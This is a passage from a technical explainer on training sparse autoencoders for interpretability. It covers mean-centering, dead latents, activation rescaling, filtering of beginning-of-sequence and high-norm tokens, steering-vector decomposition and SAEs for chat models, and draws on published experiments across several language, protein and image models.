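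For ESM3, they used SAEs with 16 active latents per token and 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.)

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts captured without centering | Concepts captured with centering |
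|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE with 2,048 latents thus captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. The number of live latents may not fully explain this. In another experiment, an uncentered ESM3 SAE with 8,192 latents had about 1,400 live ones, not far below the small centered SAE's maximum of 2,048. That experiment allowed 64 active latents per token, though, so the comparison is rough. The researchers also chose the 187 concepts from a set of 833 because SAEs for another protein model had already captured them at least moderately well, so the counts are weak evidence about harder concepts.

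Centering has a less clear effect on the quality of individual latents, as measured by monosemanticity scores. A latent's score measures how similar its most strongly activating inputs are to one another, with similarity computed using a separate model. On ESM3, centering doubled the number of latents that score above 0.5. But it also raised the number that score above zero from about 1,500 to about 5,000, so the share of these latents above 0.5 fell. The centered SAE therefore has a larger number of coherent latents, but its typical live latent may be no more coherent than before. On DINOv3, almost no latents in the uncentered SAE had a meaningful score, while most latents in the centered SAE had nonzero scores.

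All of these quality tests used data or models that produced many dead latents, so they don't show that centering improves an SAE for a model like GPT-2, where few latents were dead to begin with.

### An uneven history

SAE researchers have started the bias at the center of the data since 2023, but not consistently. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a shared bias like b and started it at the geometric median. They had found that SAEs failed on toy problems without such a bias, but they did not test its starting value separately. Simon and colleagues describe that starting value as the mean.

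The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a side effect of the shared bias. Many latents in very large SAEs fired extremely rarely and had nearly identical encoder directions. These directions put almost all their weight on a few neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. Subtracting b left those neurons at a constant nonzero value, so b did not match their usual level. Training could therefore lower a latent's activation by putting weights of the opposite sign on these neurons, as if the latent had an extra negative bias. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty killed these latents and that the common direction was only a symptom.

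By the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team had changed its recipe so that the encoder took x directly as input and both c and the decoder's bias started at zero. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The team did not test each change separately, so the result doesn't show that the shared bias was useless. The new recipe probably worked because the offsets in the team's language models were modest.

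The same recipe would be risky on a model like AlphaFold3. Without a shared bias in the encoder, a latent's pre-activation depends only on its own wᵢ and cᵢ, and neither gets a gradient from the reconstruction while the latent is dead. A latent that starts dead by ReLU would then stay dead, as happened when Simon and colleagues froze b.

The January 2025 recipe reduces this risk by setting c from the data and by adding a small penalty on inactive latents, which gives them a gradient. Anthropic considered both steps important for avoiding dead latents, but did not describe either as a remedy for the offset.

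Gao and colleagues kept the geometric median as the starting point for the decoder bias. They also subtracted from each token's activation vector the average of its own coordinates. Unlike subtracting the mean over tokens, this leaves an offset almost intact if it is concentrated in a few coordinates. *Training SAEs*, a practical guide by Stevens last updated in November 2025, recommends starting the decoder bias at zero and not subtracting the mean, since the bias can learn it during training. This is reasonable when γ is below about 5 and the mean is not large in absolute terms, but for a model like AlphaFold3 it leaves almost all the SAE's latents dead.

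### Encoding vectors that lack the offset

A trained SAE is fitted to inputs that contain the offset μ, which causes problems when people use it to interpret vectors without that offset. The most common case is a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They usually compute it by averaging activations over prompts that show a behavior and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Both averages contain μ, so the subtraction removes it.

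Suppose an SAE has b = μ and c = 0. For a steering vector v, the pre-activation of latent i is

wᵢ·(v − μ) = wᵢ·v − wᵢ·μ

The second term is the negative of the shift at the start of training. Latents that point away from μ now receive a positive contribution regardless of v. The same happens if the correction is in c instead of b.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, measured the effect in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs Google had released for it. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts, then encoded it and a vector of zeros for comparison. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors. The strongest, latent 4888, had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and the next had 36.3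 and 35.9. The most active latents therefore reflected the SAE's biases rather than corrigibility.

Latent 4888 has an encoder bias of 86.2. On ordinary text, the activations have a large negative component along its encoder direction, and the bias brings the pre-activation back to around zero. The steering vector lacks that component, so nothing offsets the bias. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations. Mayne and colleagues found that scaling the vector up to a normal activation length did not help, because scaling cannot restore a component that the subtraction removed.

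Adding μ to the steering vector before encoding would restore the missing component, but another problem would remain. A steering vector can have a negative component along a latent's direction, which an SAE can't represent because its latent values are non-negative. Of the latents active on either group of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behavior. The SAE sets these latents to zero when it encodes the steering vector, and may activate unrelated ones instead. For example, latent 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it and toward latent 3517, whose direction is nearly opposite (cosine −0.82). Encoding the steering vector therefore activated latent 3517, although it rarely fired on either group of prompts.

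Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding both groups of activations first and subtracting the latent values afterwards. The SAE then only receives inputs like those it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. However, each difference contains the errors of two encodings. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), steering methods based on SAEs commonly use this order, encoding contrasting inputs separately and selecting latents by comparing their values.

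The decoder adds b to every output, so decoding a few latents and adding the result to a model's activations adds the offset a second time. A steering method for image models in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) avoids this by decoding an input's active latents twice, once amplified and once unchanged, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels b and leaves only the latents' contribution.

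Another option is to train an SAE directly on difference vectors. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from one dataset with its nearest neighbor from a contrasting one, and trained a small BatchTopK SAE on the differences. They left out centering and the decoder bias so that every reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions only. In their setting, the mean is close to the steering vector they want to decompose, so subtracting it would remove most of what they are looking for. Their SAE could still start with dead latents if the mean difference were large compared with the variation around it. They could check for this before training by computing γ on the difference vectors.

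## Rescaling activations

Centering removes the shared offset but does little about the uneven sizes of tokens, which strongly affect an SAE's training loss. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every token with an error of 10% of its norm. On a token of norm 100, the error has length 10 and adds 100 to the loss. On a token of norm 3,000, it has length 300 and adds 90,000, which is 900 times as much. If 1.4% of tokens have norm 3,000 and the rest have norm 100, the large tokens account for 93% of the loss. (The 1.4% matches GPT-2's middle layer, but the norms are only illustrative.)

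Researchers rescale activations in several ways before training. In the table, x̄ is the average of one token's coordinates and **1** is a vector of ones.

| Rescaling | What the SAE receives | Can the trained weights absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar for the dataset | s·x | yes |
| Unit norm per token | x/‖x‖ | no, restoring the scale takes each token's norm |
| Coordinate average removed, then unit norm | (x − x̄**1**)/‖x − x̄**1**‖ | no, restoring the scale takes each token's average and norm |
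| z-scoring | (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ for each coordinate j | yes |

### One scalar for the whole dataset

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, divides activations by their root mean square norm, so that the mean squared norm becomes 1. Anthropic scales activations to an average norm of √d, which gives a typical coordinate a size of about 1. Tokens with huge norms distort Gemma Scope's scale more. In the example above, the root mean square norm is 369 and the average norm is 141, so ordinary tokens end up at 0.27 of the target norm with Gemma Scope's method and at 0.71 with Anthropic's.

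The main purpose of rescaling is to make training settings transfer between layers and models. Multiplying activations by s multiplies the squared error by s² but the L1 penalty only by s, so a fixed L1 coefficient has less influence where activations are large. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in GPT-2, using one coefficient for every layer gave an L0 on the order of 100 in some layers and 10 in others. L0 tended to rise with a layer's mean norm, though the fit was loose. The post's remedy was to cap latent values at 1 and multiply the L1 coefficient by the square of each layer's mean norm. This removed the correlation, but training took longer and reconstruction was slightly worse.

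Rescaling a layer's activations by a single scalar does not equalize the L1 penalty's relative effect on tokens with different norms. If a single latent with value z reconstructs a token of norm m that lies exactly along its decoder direction, the loss is αz + (m − z)², where α is the L1 coefficient. The minimum is at z = m − α/2. With α = 10, the reconstruction is 5% too short at norm 100 and 0.17% too short at norm 3,000. The post predicts that this shrinkage is worse for inputs with high norms, but in this simple case tokens with low norms shrink by a larger fraction.

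TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so rescaling by a scalar s matters less to them. The Adam optimizer's step sizes hardly depend on the scale of the gradients, so the encoder and decoder weights train almost identically at any scale, but the biases don't, because how far they have to move depends on s. AlphaFold3's mean has a norm of about 80,000 over 384 coordinates. Rescaling the norm to √384, or about 20, would bring the mean roughly 4,000 times closer to zero without changing the size of b's steps. The offset severity γ would still be about 15, so just as many latents would start out dead, but b should reach the mean much sooner.

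After training, the scalar s can be folded into the biases. If the SAE learned biases b′ and c′ on scaled data, then b = b′/s and c = c′/s give the same reconstruction on raw data, with W and D unchanged and all latent values divided by s. JumpReLU thresholds also need to be divided by s.

The scalar multiplies every token's squared error by s², so it doesn't change the outliers' share of the loss. The 1.4% of tokens with high norms still account for 93% of it.

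### Unit norm for every token

Dividing each token's activation by its norm turns the squared error into a squared relative error. In the example, the large tokens' share of the loss falls from 93% to 1.4%, which is their share of the data. The latents carry no information about the norm, so the user multiplies the SAE's output by the token's stored norm to return to the original scale. Scores measured before and after this multiplication are not directly comparable.

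The method also makes a latent's value depend on everything else in the token. If a concept adds a vector of length 10, normalization shrinks that vector to length 0.1 in a token with norm 100, but to about 0.003 in a token with norm 3,000.

OpenAI's version, which Gao and colleagues used, subtracts the average of the token's coordinates before rescaling. This suits GPT-2, whose LayerNorm subtracts the same average before each block. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract it, so in those models the latents lose a component that the model can use.

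Neither version removes a shared offset. In set A, where every token has a first coordinate near 50 and a second near 0, dividing by the norm leaves the first coordinate near 1 and the second within about 0.02 of zero. γ rises from 35 to about 50. The number of latents dead at initialization stays the same, because it doesn't depend on token norms.

Simon and colleagues tested per-token normalization to a norm of √d on layer 24 of the protein model ESM3. It reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained on raw activations. On artificial data with γ = 40, the method did not solve the dead-latent problem, and the decoder directions matched the true ones less well. ESM3's tokens already have similar norms, so normalizing them is almost the same as multiplying them all by one scalar. The drop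 in dead latents therefore probably comes from the shorter distance that b has to move. The loss of concepts has no clear explanation, but it shows that an SAE can get worse even when fewer of its latents are dead. Simon and colleagues leave open how the method affects models whose token norms vary widely, such as DINOv3, where it would change the data most.

### Standardizing each coordinate

Z-scoring centers each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, so that errors in every coordinate count equally. It is more effective against massive activations than rescaling by a single scalar. Suppose 1.4% of tokens share the same huge values in 3 of 768 coordinates. After z-scoring, each of those values is about 8.4, however large it was before. These tokens have a norm of about 31, compared with 28 for ordinary tokens, and account for about 1.8% of the loss if all tokens have the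 same relative error.

However, the tokens with huge activations inflate σ in those three coordinates, so dividing by σ shrinks any variation there among ordinary tokens to almost nothing. Coordinates that barely vary gain as much weight as the rest, even if their variation is mostly noise. Z-scoring also works on one coordinate at a time, so it can leave a dominant direction in place when that direction is spread over many coordinates.

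Z-scoring can be folded exactly into the autoencoder's parameters by dividing each column of the encoder matrix by the matching σⱼ, multiplying each row of the decoder matrix by σⱼ, and replacing coordinate j of the shared bias, b′ⱼ, with μⱼ + σⱼb′ⱼ. The decoder directions then no longer have length one, and the angles between them change, so two latents with similar decoder directions in z-scored space may have less similar ones in the original space.

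In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) trained TopK SAEs on z-scored activations from five language models, using statistics from the training data only. Their main experiments, which swapped latent values between languages, encoded activations at their native scale instead. A check in normalized space on representative layers gave stable results for the Qwen models. In general, switching scales is safe only after the mean and standard deviation used for z-scoring have been folded into the SAE's weights. Otherwise the SAE receives inputs unlike its training data.

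### High-norm tokens under BatchTopK

Token norms affect both the loss and which latents are active. Doubling a token's norm doubles the part of each pre-activation that comes from the token. This has little effect on which latents TopK selects, but BatchTopK ranks pre-activations across the whole batch, so tokens with larger norms tend to get more active latents.

We can estimate the size of the advantage for an untrained SAE with 3,072 latents and an average of 64 active latents per token. A batch of 4,096 tokens has 262,144 slots for active latents. If 57 of the tokens (1.4%) have norms 30 times higher than the others, and the data has no shared offset, nearly half of all latents are active on each large token. Those 57 tokens take about 32% of the slots, which lowers the average for ordinary tokens from 64 to about 44. Training changes these numbers but is unlikely to reverse the imbalance,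 because the large tokens account for so much of the loss.

### Scoring latents by direction

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed the encoder so that it depends less on norm. Their pre-activation for latent i is

zᵢ = m‖x − b‖ᵃ cos(x − b, wᵢ) + cᵢ

where the scale m and the exponent a are learned. With a = 1 this is an inner product, as in an ordinary SAE, up to a constant factor. With a = 0 only the direction matters. One version has a single exponent for all latents, and the other adds a learned adjustment for each latent. The decoder and the loss stay the same.

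The argument for this design comes from the model's own normalization. Before each block, RMSNorm replaces x by √d·x/‖x‖ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so the block receives the direction of x but not its length. In a test without any SAE, Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms did.

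The norm still helps determine how much a token's vector can change in later blocks, however. Each block adds its output to the unnormalized vector, so the same output turns a short vector much further than a long one. Random pairs also rarely include the few tokens with massive activations, so the test provides little evidence about them.

The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, with BatchTopK, AuxK, and b starting at the geometric median. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent identifies a labelled concept, averaged over eight datasets:

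| Encoder | FVU | Probing accuracy | Learned exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.230 | 0.667 | none |
| Cosine, shared exponent | 0.231 | 0.808 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, exponent per latent | 0.229 | 0.813 | 0.08 on average |
| Unit-norm input, output rescaled to the token's norm | 0.233 | 0.783 | none |

Training could have raised each latent's exponent to 1, but none exceeded 0.5. With an exponent of 0.26, a token with 30 times the norm has pre-activations only about 2.4 times as large, before the encoder bias. In the BatchTopK example, this would cut the large tokens' share of the slots from 32% to about 13%. The method in the last row of the table is close to ordinary per-token normalization with a stored norm, although its loss still uses the original scale. It achieves about four fifths of the gain without a learned exponent.

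To find where the gain came from, Naihin and Stambler matched latents between the ordinary and the cosine SAE by their activations and decoder directions. Only 8,661 had a match. When probing used matched latents alone, the gap shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0, so most of the advantage came from latents that the ordinary SAE had not learned. The ordinary SAE's unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. Naihin and Stambler interpret these latents as norm detectors, but acknowledge that they may represent something the eight datasets don't test. BatchTopK lets more latents activate on high-norm tokens whatever those latents represent, which accounts for part of the 86%.

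Reweighting the ordinary SAE's loss to equalize gradients across norms closed only 1.9–6.8% of the probing gap. This suggests that correcting the loss is not enough while norms still influence which latents are selected. Cosine scoring also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points with per-token TopK, so competition across the batch doesn't fully explain the gap.

One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the others. On the highest-norm quarter of tokens, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were reportedly 9.5 times as long as the inputs, which implies a squared error at least 72 times the token's squared norm. If errors that large were typical of a quarter of all tokens, the overall FVU could not be 0.230. Dividing by the variance within each quarter, as the paper does, doesn't resolve the conflict. The two figures may come from different samples or averages, and the probing results are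 better evidence.

The advantage was also smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points, and it disappeared in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. On the sentiment task, the ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better. A language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable in every version, so individual latents were no easier to explain. Naihin and Stambler did not test JumpReLU.

An early run on layer 27 removed the norm from the encoder completely, using pure cosine scores and no learned scale. In that run, 97% of latents died because latent values near 1 could not reconstruct activations with norms around 400. Giving each latent its own unrestricted exponent killed 83% in the same layer. Latents that grew slightly faster raised the selection threshold for the rest, and about 43,000 died within 500 steps. Starting every latent from a shared exponent and learning small differences reduced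 the share of dead latents to 0.4%. The initial scale m also matters. Starting it at √d (64) killed every latent in an early layer of Mistral-7B, where activations have a norm of about 6.

### Recording after the normalization layer

OSU NLP Group solved the problem for Bird-MAE, the birdsong model for which about 80% of latents started dead, by recording activations at a different place in the network. They found the outlier coordinate by comparing a histogram of the activations with one from DINOv3, which had given them no trouble, and then traced it through the network. Its value jumped to about 2,200 in the first feed-forward block and stayed large afterward. This doesn't disrupt the model because its learned LayerNorm gains are close to zero for that coordinate.

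The OSU NLP Group therefore recorded the output of the LayerNorm before each feed-forward block instead of the residual stream. They report that SAE training then worked normally, but they don't give a new count of dead latents.

This fix requires the learned gain. Suppose one of 1,024 coordinates is 3,500 and the others are around 5. Rescaling the vector to a norm of 32 (√1,024) leaves the outlier at almost 32 and shrinks the others to about 0.05. The gain then removes the outlier. Cosine scoring has the same weakness as plain rescaling because it ignores the gain. Naihin and Stambler suggest, as future work, including the gain in the score.

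Recording activations after the LayerNorm also means the SAE's latents represent the input to one feed-forward block. Replacing that input with a reconstruction directly affects the block but not the residual stream that bypasses it.

### Settings in common libraries

SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, controls rescaling with the setting `normalize_activations`. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library's guide, recommends the value `expected_average_only_in` to match Anthropic's setup. In an older version of the SAELens source code, this option computes a single scalar, √d divided by an average norm estimated from 1,000 batches by default. The name can mislead users into expecting each token to be normalized. It also explains why Simon and colleagues attribute the per-token method to Anthropic, whose setup the library reproduces with one scalar.

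The guide's JumpReLU example with Anthropic's settings uses an initial threshold of 0.1 and a bandwidth of 2.0. The bandwidth is the width of the zone around each threshold within which pre-activations contribute gradients to that threshold. These values assume scaled activations. On raw activations with coordinates in the thousands, very few pre-activations would fall in the zone, so the thresholds would hardly train.

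SAELens also accepts `none` and `layer_norm`, and the model card *olmo 3 7b think saes* lists SAEs trained with each. At layer 15, with the same width and k, the scores are nearly identical, 0.3033 for raw activations (`none`) and 0.3045 for `layer_norm`. This suggests that the choice matters little at that layer, provided both scores use the same scale.

Other libraries use clearer names. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* describes token-wise, batch-wise and dataset-wise options, all of which are meant to give activations an average norm of √d. The dataset-wise option uses an average norm that the library stores before training. In saev, the library behind the Bird-MAE work, OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data.config* lists separate `scale_mean` and `scale_norm` switches, both on by default.

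## Leaving out beginning-of-sequence and other high-norm tokens

Rescaling can reduce the influence of massive activations on training, but the SAE still has to use latents to reconstruct them. Several large SAE releases avoid this by leaving tokens with massive activations out of the training data. In the earlier example of tokens with norms of 100 and 3,000, dropping the large ones removes 93% of the loss and lowers the root mean square norm from 369 to 100. Little information is lost, because these tokens have almost the same vector regardless of the text.

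### Filtering by position or by norm

To filter by position or token type, the developer runs the language model on complete texts, including any BOS marker, and records the activations at one layer. The training program then discards either the activations at the first position or those of BOS markers, end-of-sequence (EOS) markers and padding (filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length). The model's input doesn't change, so the remaining tokens still attend to the BOS marker.

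A norm filter discards every token whose norm exceeds a chosen multiple, such as 10 times, of the median norm in a sample of tokens at the layer. The median is a better reference than the mean because a few very large norms barely change it. In the example, the median is 100, so the cutoff would be 1,000. A norm filter also works when high-norm tokens appear at unpredictable positions, as in image models, where they are often background patches. Adding "register" tokens to these models is another remedy.

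Developers can measure the norm before or after subtracting the mean, and Delisle and Tan use both methods, in different experiments. The choice matters when high-norm tokens are common. Suppose a fraction p of tokens share the same vector of length s, and the rest are near zero. The mean then has length ps, so after subtraction the ordinary tokens have a norm of about ps and the high-norm ones about (1 − p)s. Their ratio is (1 − p)/p. At p = 1.4% this is 70, well above a cutoff of 10. Once p exceeds 1/11, the ratio drops below 10 and the filter removes nothing. This could happen with prompts of ten tokens or fewer, where the first token makes up at least a tenth of the data. Subtracting the geometric median instead avoids the problem.

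Either filter should run before the developer computes the mean, the scale or the principal components, since high-norm tokens distort all three. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* describes a library that filters tokens while generating activations, then saves the activations to disk. A developer who later wants the activations for a discarded token has to run the language model again.

### Where the huge tokens are

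A position filter only works if the huge tokens are where the developer expects them. Delisle and Tan tested this by leaving out tokens from middle-layer activations and recomputing the principal components. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | BOS marker added | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
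| GPT-2 | no | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | no | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | no | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama when the text starts with a BOS marker. In Pythia and Qwen, it removes much of the variance along PC1 but barely changes PC1's share of the total. For Qwen, the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance falls from about 770:1 to about 310:1, so more than half of the PC1 variance was at the first position. The remaining PC1 variance still dominates, so a filter has to catch nearly every high-norm token to reduce PC1's share noticeably.

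The remaining huge tokens in Pythia don't seem to be spread evenly through the text. In a separate measurement on Pythia-160M, PC1 held 87.6% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% in chunks of 512, and 33.0% in contexts of 2,049 tokens. Each fourfold increase in context length cut the ratio of PC1 variance to the rest by a factor of about 3.5 to 4, as one would expect if every context contained roughly the same number of huge tokens. With the first position left out, PC1 still held 80.0% at 128 tokens and 55.0% at 512, so the first token accounts for only some of the huge tokens. Longer contexts therefore reduce PC1's share of the variance even without a filter.

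### Llama and Gemma with and without the marker

Switching off the BOS marker in Llama doesn't avoid massive activations, and it makes them harder to exclude. PC1's share rises slightly to 98.2% and is still 91.3% after dropping the first position, so some later tokens must now have massive activations too. With the marker present, they occur predictably at its position. This may be because full stops and line breaks attend to the marker in early layers when it is present, but mostly to themselves when it is absent.

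Developers often prepare text by joining documents and cutting the result into blocks of equal length, so many blocks begin in the middle of a document without a BOS token. A filter that removes only BOS tokens misses the first token of each of these blocks, which is likely to carry a massive activation in Llama.

In Gemma, by contrast, PC1 holds only 8.8% of the variance when the marker is left out of the input, so no ordinary word takes on the marker's role. Leaving it out is still a poor remedy, because Gemma's input normally starts with the marker, and an SAE should train on the activations that occur in normal use. It is better to keep the marker in the input and drop its activation from the SAE's training data, which leaves PC1 with 14.9% of the variance.

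Dropping the first position in Gemma lowers PC1's share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, even though the marker is the first token of every text. Padding probably explains this. Delisle and Tan's filter removes the first slot of the padded array, and Gemma's tokenizer normally pads on the left, so in a short text the filter removes padding and leaves the marker. The token counts support this explanation. Switching on the marker in 128 texts added only 78 tokens, so 50 texts already filled the 128-token window and each lost a token to make room. The filter removes the marker only in those 50 texts, which should lower PC1's share to about 66.5%, very close to the measured value. With a 512-token window, which none of the texts filled, dropping the first slot changed nothing. Filtering by token identity avoids this problem because it removes the marker wherever it appears.

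### What the released suites leave out

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) excluded BOS, EOS and padding tokens both when collecting activations and when averaging scores. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) largely kept this method when training SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models. Excluding special tokens seems to suit at least Gemma-2-2B, whose PC1 share falls to 14.9% without them.

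In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) truncated each document to 1,024 tokens, prepended a BOS token, and excluded BOS and EOS activations from training. This matches the Llama setup in which PC1's share falls to 2.9%. They report that dead latents were rarely an issue and that they needed no auxiliary loss. Excluding these activations may have contributed, but they did not train SAEs with them included for comparison.

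The same rule would do little for Qwen, which has no BOS marker by default and has tokens with very large norms at other positions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead describes removing activations with extremely large norms to stabilize the reconstruction loss. It reports finding these outliers most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The paper credits the filter to Marks and colleagues (2024) but gives no cutoff, so users can't know exactly which tokens the SAEs were trained on.

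### What happens on the excluded tokens

A filtered SAE can fail badly on the tokens missing from its training data. Delisle and Tan evaluated the released SAEs for Qwen3-8B on all tokens, and then on tokens below 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. These are the results for SAEs with 50 active latents per token:

| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | FVU, all tokens | PC1 share, below 10 times the median | FVU, below 10 times the median |
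|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 1.02 | 2.9% | 0.24 |
| 18 | 99.1% | 0.23 | 2.5% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 75.0% | 0.07 | 8.0% | 0.28 |

The filter removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or roughly one in each 128-token context, which fits the Qwen team's remark about first tokens. At layer 7, the SAE explains 76% of the variance when those tokens are removed, but does worse than always predicting the mean when they are included.

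About half of the layer 7 error on all tokens comes from underestimating the spike along PC1. The rest is in other directions, where the SAE adds large components that the real activations don't have. The error in those directions is 178 times the activations' variance there. Increasing the number of active latents per token from 50 to 100 raises the FVU on all tokens from 1.02 to 1.10, although it lowers the FVU on ordinary tokens from 0.24 to 0.21.

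At layer 18, the filter raises FVU from 0.23 to 0.33, even though the SAE's output is the same on every token. The unfiltered score looks better because the spikes make up almost all of the variance and the SAE happens to get their size roughly right. The filtered score measures how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens.

The same multiple of the median norm can work as a cutoff in the middle of a network and fail near the end. At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median removed the same share of tokens and gave identical scores, so there is a wide gap between ordinary and high-norm tokens. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed almost nothing, while 10 times still removed 0.8% of tokens. This is probably because the norms of ordinary tokens grow from layer to layer while those of high-norm tokens stay about the same, which brings the two groups closer together.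 A histogram of norms at each layer would show where the gap is.

The SAE for layer 30 reconstructs even the tokens with huge norms well. Its FVU outside PC1 is 0.30 with these tokens included and 0.31 with them excluded. It may have been trained on them, in which case the Qwen team's unstated cutoff was too high to remove them at that layer.

### Using a filtered SAE

An SAE trained on filtered data needs the same filter at inference. When splicing reconstructions into the model, the program should replace only the activations of tokens that pass the filter and leave the others unchanged. The excluded activations can't be deleted, because models depend on their spikes, and replacing them with the SAE's output is risky. In a controlled test on GPT-2, the model's loss was 5.32 with an SAE trained on norm-filtered data applied at every token, compared with 4.11 with an SAE trained on all tokens.

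A bad reconstruction of a token can raise the average loss even if that token is masked when averaging. For example, if the SAE replaces the BOS activation, attention heads that use BOS as a sink receive a distorted vector. This can worsen predictions at every later token, and those losses still count toward the average. The loss increases from splicing in an SAE are therefore comparable between two evaluations only if both left the same activations untouched.

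When *steering* adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations, the excluded tokens matter little. Adding a vector of length 50 at a right angle turns a token of norm 100 by about 27 degrees, but a token of norm 3,000 by only about 1 degree. Replacing the activation with the decoding of a changed set of latents is riskier, because it overwrites the spike. Adding only the difference between the decodings of the changed and original latents also leaves the spike in place, and the SAE's bias cancels out.

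The choice of latents to steer is more vulnerable. The common method, which *Qwen-Scope* also describes, compares each latent's average activation on texts with and without some property. Suppose a latent has a value of 300 on the high-norm first token and zero everywhere else. Its average is 30 over a text of 10 tokens and 10 over a text of 30. If the texts with the property happen to be shorter, the latent looks strongly related to the property. Dropping the excluded tokens before averaging prevents this.

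For *circuit tracing*, which follows how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers, the excluded tokens must still appear in the graph. One option is to treat the whole activation at each excluded token as a single node. The graph can then show that a head attended to the BOS marker, although it can't break the marker's contribution down into latents. Without that node, the head would appear to have received nothing, even though its attention to the marker may have kept it from adding anything else.

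### Markers in chat models

Filtering by token type is harder to justify in models trained for conversation. Their input contains markers that open and close each turn and labels that identify the speaker. These are also special tokens, but they carry information about the conversation's structure.

In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue for training on these tokens. Their method, FAST, formats each conversation with the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately, instead of joining conversations into blocks. They compared it with two versions of block training, one on general text and one on the same chat data. Each SAE was trained on about 41 million tokens.

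For SAEs that use ReLU with L1 at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reconstruction errors on special tokens were 0.65 for FAST, 1.51 for blocks of chat data and 5.20 for blocks of general text. The paper's abstract presents these numbers as ordinary squared errors, but a footnote explains that they are base-2 logarithms. The actual gap is therefore much larger, with an error about 23 times as high for general text as for FAST. Most of this gap comes from the choice of data. Switching from general text to chat data reduced the error by a factor of about 13, and processing conversations separately reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. For JumpReLU SAEs, the error for general text was about 54 times as high as for FAST.

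General text contains few or no chat markers, so the gap between general text and chat data roughly indicates what happens when an SAE never trains on the markers. This doesn't directly test filtering, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. The paper includes no experiment comparing two SAEs trained on the same conversations, one with the markers and one without.

Li and colleagues also looked for latents that activate strongly on special tokens and steered the models with them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used latents tied to the marker that opens a turn. Moderate steering made some answers more relevant and better organized, while strong steering made the model repeat itself and switch languages. They call these experiments preliminary, and they used only ten test questions, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

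These latents might also represent something other than conversation structure. In Qwen's chat format, the text begins with the same marker that opens every turn, and massive activations are common at the first token. Li and colleagues ranked latents by their average maximum activation, which favors latents that respond to these massive activations. A latent could therefore rank highly because it helps reconstruct the first token, even if it activates weakly on later markers. Comparing its activations on the first and later markers would show whether this is happening.

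Evidence from SAEs trained on base models is more reassuring, but it doesn't directly address turn markers. He and colleagues tested their Llama SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of the model, using 4,000 chat histories. At layer 15, splicing in one of the wider SAEs raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text. They caution that chat tasks may be less sensitive to errors. Turn markers are also a small share of the tokens, so an SAE could reconstruct them poorly without much effect on the average loss.

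Developers of SAEs for chat models have made different choices. McDougall and colleagues continued training base-model SAEs on conversations, with replies generated by the Gemma model itself. They list only padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens as masked in their scores, and give no separate rule for turn markers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models but uses FineWeb-Edu, which is educational web text where chat markers are presumably rare.

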